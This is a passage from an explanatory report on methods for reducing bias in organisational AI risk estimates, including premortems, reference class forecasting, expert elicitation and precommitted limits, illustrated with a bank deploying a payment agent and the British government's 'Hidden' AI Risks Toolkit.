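Forecasting tournaments score people's predictions against what happens, which avoids the problem of judging how they argue. In tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies from 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training, which included how to use base rates. The training made their forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. These forecasters could learn from their results because the questions were about political and economic events that would be settled within months, whereas the bank may wait decades for a result on C.

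### Imagining failure and looking up past failures

A premortem is a meeting before a project starts, in which the leader announces that the project has failed badly. Everyone privately writes down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the lists run out. Afterwards, the leader revises the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method as a way to counter overconfidence and let people voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

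In a 1989 experiment, people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had already happened. The experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. *The premortem*, an online chapter on the method, gives this experiment as the source of the common claim that a premortem makes a team 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome.

Two later experiments are more useful. In 2010, Beth Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for locking down a university during a flu epidemic. Premortems lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its faults did. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff put 101 experienced managers and engineers into small teams to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges rated the risks without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative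 and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. They also found more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based.

A premortem doesn't measure how likely any of these failures is. It may distort people's estimates, since people tend to judge an event more likely once they can picture it. In Veinott's experiment, confidence rose most in the premortem group after people had thought of solutions, but that confidence is justified only if the solutions work.

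In reference class forecasting, the forecaster picks a class of similar past projects by other people, finds out how they turned out, and adjusts that result only for good reasons. The method is meant to counter the planning fallacy and comparative optimism. Buehler's experiments, described earlier, lend it some support. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with standard forecasting techniques on real projects and found it the most accurate for cost and duration. The British Treasury tells departments to raise their cost estimates according to how far past projects overran.

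The method would therefore help the bank predict when the mitigation for C will be ready, because many software projects have run late. It is much less useful for estimating the probability of C. If the bank finds 50 system-years of payment agents with no runaway losses, that record is consistent with any yearly probability up to about 6%, but the bank needs to know whether the probability is above 0.2%. If it counts all automated trading and payment systems, it might find six large losses in 1,000 system-years, or 0.6% a year, but many of those systems will have little in common with its agent. A manager who wants a low figure can also choose the class that gives one. The bank can make this harder by having someone choose the class before anyone looks up its record.

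### Collecting estimates separately

In structured expert elicitation, several experts receive the same information and privately give a low, a high and a best estimate. They discuss their reasons, then privately revise their estimates, which someone combines using a rule fixed beforehand. This should reduce anchoring on the first speaker, pressure to agree and overly narrow ranges. In the earlier example, the chair of the bank's committee spoke first and the 2% estimate for C was lost. This method would have preserved it.

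Some versions also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke evaluated this weighting in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and precision.

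Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI risks. An expert who knows how often payment software crashes may have no special insight into agents that misread instructions. The procedure also can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has. Nobody can yet check the ratings in the 2026 Delphi study of AI risks against events.

### Near misses, fixed limits and reviewers

Managers can encourage staff to treat a near miss as a warning. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* found that people working on unmanned NASA missions reported more near misses when the organisation put more emphasis on safety and when more was at stake. In follow-up laboratory experiments, both factors made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. This remedy targets outcome bias, but an organisation can recognise a near miss and still do nothing about it.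 Telling staff that every near miss was a narrow escape could also make them overlook evidence that a safeguard worked.

Another method is to decide in advance what will trigger a response and what the response will be. This is meant to stop people from moving the trigger once they are used to a problem or invested in a project. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less money into a failing course of action if they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change their approach if they missed it. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of "if this happens, I will do that" plans and found that they made people considerably more likely to reach their goals.

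Those people were mostly pursuing goals they wanted to reach. An organisation that no longer wants to keep to a limit can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Sometimes it should, because whoever set the limit may have known less than people know now. One safeguard is to require that someone who doesn't gain from the launch approve any change, with the reasons in writing.

The same person could review the launch itself, with the power to delay it. Staw's 1976 experiment, described earlier, gives some support for this, since students put less money into a struggling division when somebody else had originally chosen it. EY's survey found that formal reviews usually uncovered problems, but it did not compare reviewers who could delay a launch with those who could only advise. A reviewer may also become too cautious if the bank blames them for every accident but never for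 delaying a useful product. Fasolo and colleagues cite experiments in which having to justify decisions to others reduced overconfidence, and another in which it led people to give more weight to irrelevant information.

### The British government's toolkit

Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) combines several of these methods. British civil servants wrote it after building Assist, a generative AI tool that people in more than 200 government organisations use for communications work. Its "hidden" risks are undramatic ones that people may not notice until they have caused harm. For example, if AI takes over all of an employee's easy tasks, the employee may tire from doing only difficult ones, and managers may never connect the resulting fall in productivity with the AI.

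The toolkit has five steps. An organisation forms a group with varied skills, looks for risks using questions in six categories, ranks them, assigns and monitors mitigations, and holds regular reviews. The categories cover:

- poor checking of the AI's output
- use of the tool for unsuitable tasks
- people's feelings about AI and what its introduction signals to them
- disruption to the way people work
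- ethics
- loss of human contact and overreliance on technology

The guide calls the process a "pre-mortem". It warns that without a structure, media attention, office politics and personal preferences can determine which risks people look at. The questions should help by directing people to subjects they might not have thought of themselves.

The Assist team listed over 100 possible risks and cut them to 33 in workshops, based on how likely and severe the team expected each to be. These estimates are still impressions, so the biases described earlier could affect them as much as any other ranking. Government Communications acknowledges that such judgements are hard and says the team kept revising them. The team gave each member a category of risk to watch and met for 45 minutes every two weeks to discuss the risks.

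The toolkit describes this experience in detail, but it doesn't compare the team's results with those of a team that didn't use the toolkit. Like the 64-factor checklist for rating AI risks, it is a sensible but untested proposal. Researchers could test it by giving some teams the questions and others the same amount of time to brainstorm, then checking which teams had listed more of the problems that later occurred.

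### Two methods at the bank

Suppose the bank's analyst estimates C by multiplying the same three chances as in the earlier example, but puts the last one, that nobody stops the payments in time, at 0.02. C's probability is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, too low to justify the mitigation. The bank then holds a premortem, in which staff imagine that the agent has lost $200m. The operations manager writes that it happened at night, when nobody was watching. The analyst had assumed that somebody was always watching, and raises the last figure to 0.1. This raises C's probability to 0.005 and the mitigation's expected saving from $0.1m to $0.5m.

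The premortem corrected an omission that arose because knowledge was split between teams, but it hasn't shown that 0.1 is the right figure. Someone who found the story especially convincing might have said 0.5, so the bank should collect the new estimates privately, preferably including some from people who weren't in the room.

The second method is to set a limit in advance. Before launch, the bank writes a rule that if the agent ever starts a series of wrong payments, even one that costs nothing, staff must approve every payment above $10,000 until they find the cause. In the earlier example, a fragile agent had a 40% chance each year of a near miss without a loss and a 10% chance of a serious failure, so the near miss would come first about four times in five, giving the bank a chance to act. A safe agent would trigger the rule in only about 2% of years.

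This corrects the tendency to treat a near miss as a success, and nobody has to argue for caution on the day. But it doesn't help in the one case in five where the serious failure is the first sign of trouble. It also works only if the employee who stopped the payments reports them and nobody reclassifies the incident as a test.

### When a remedy makes things worse

Biases can offset each other, so removing one of them can make a decision worse. Suppose risk B, the leak of customer data, has a yearly probability of 0.1. After a widely reported leak, the bank's manager thinks the probability for a typical bank is 0.2, but also believes that this bank is twice as safe as the others. The two errors cancel, and the manager correctly buys the mitigation. If a course on availability bias corrects only the first error, the estimate falls to 0.05 and the manager drops the mitigation. Morewedge and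 colleagues mention smokers as a real case. Some research suggests that smokers overestimate the dangers of smoking, so correcting them might lead them to smoke more.

A bank can guard against this by checking its estimates against outcomes where it has enough outcomes to compare, as it does for wrong answers to customers. If its estimates are already about right on average, telling everyone to be more pessimistic will make the estimates worse. The bank can't make this check for rare risks like C, so it should be wary of any correction that always pushes estimates in the same direction.

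Procedures can also become a formality. The British toolkit gives the example of a hiring manager who has to check an AI's scores for job applicants, finds them plausible and never changes any, so the check becomes a "tick box" exercise. The same can happen to a premortem if people copy their reasons from the last one. The bank could look at how often its premortems have changed a plan. If none of the last 50 did, the plans may have been excellent, but more likely people have stopped trying. The bank could also occasionally put a known fault in a practice plan to see whether anyone finds it.

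None of these methods gives an organisation a reason to care about harm to other people. More accurate estimates could even leave customers worse off. In the earlier example, the bank declined a $0.4m mitigation that would have saved it only $0.25m, although its customers would have gained much more. If the bank had thought a leak twice as likely as it was, it would have expected to save $0.5m and paid for the mitigation. If training then corrected that error, the bank would stop paying and its customers would lose the protection. A change in incentives, such as the liability law described earlier, could prevent this.
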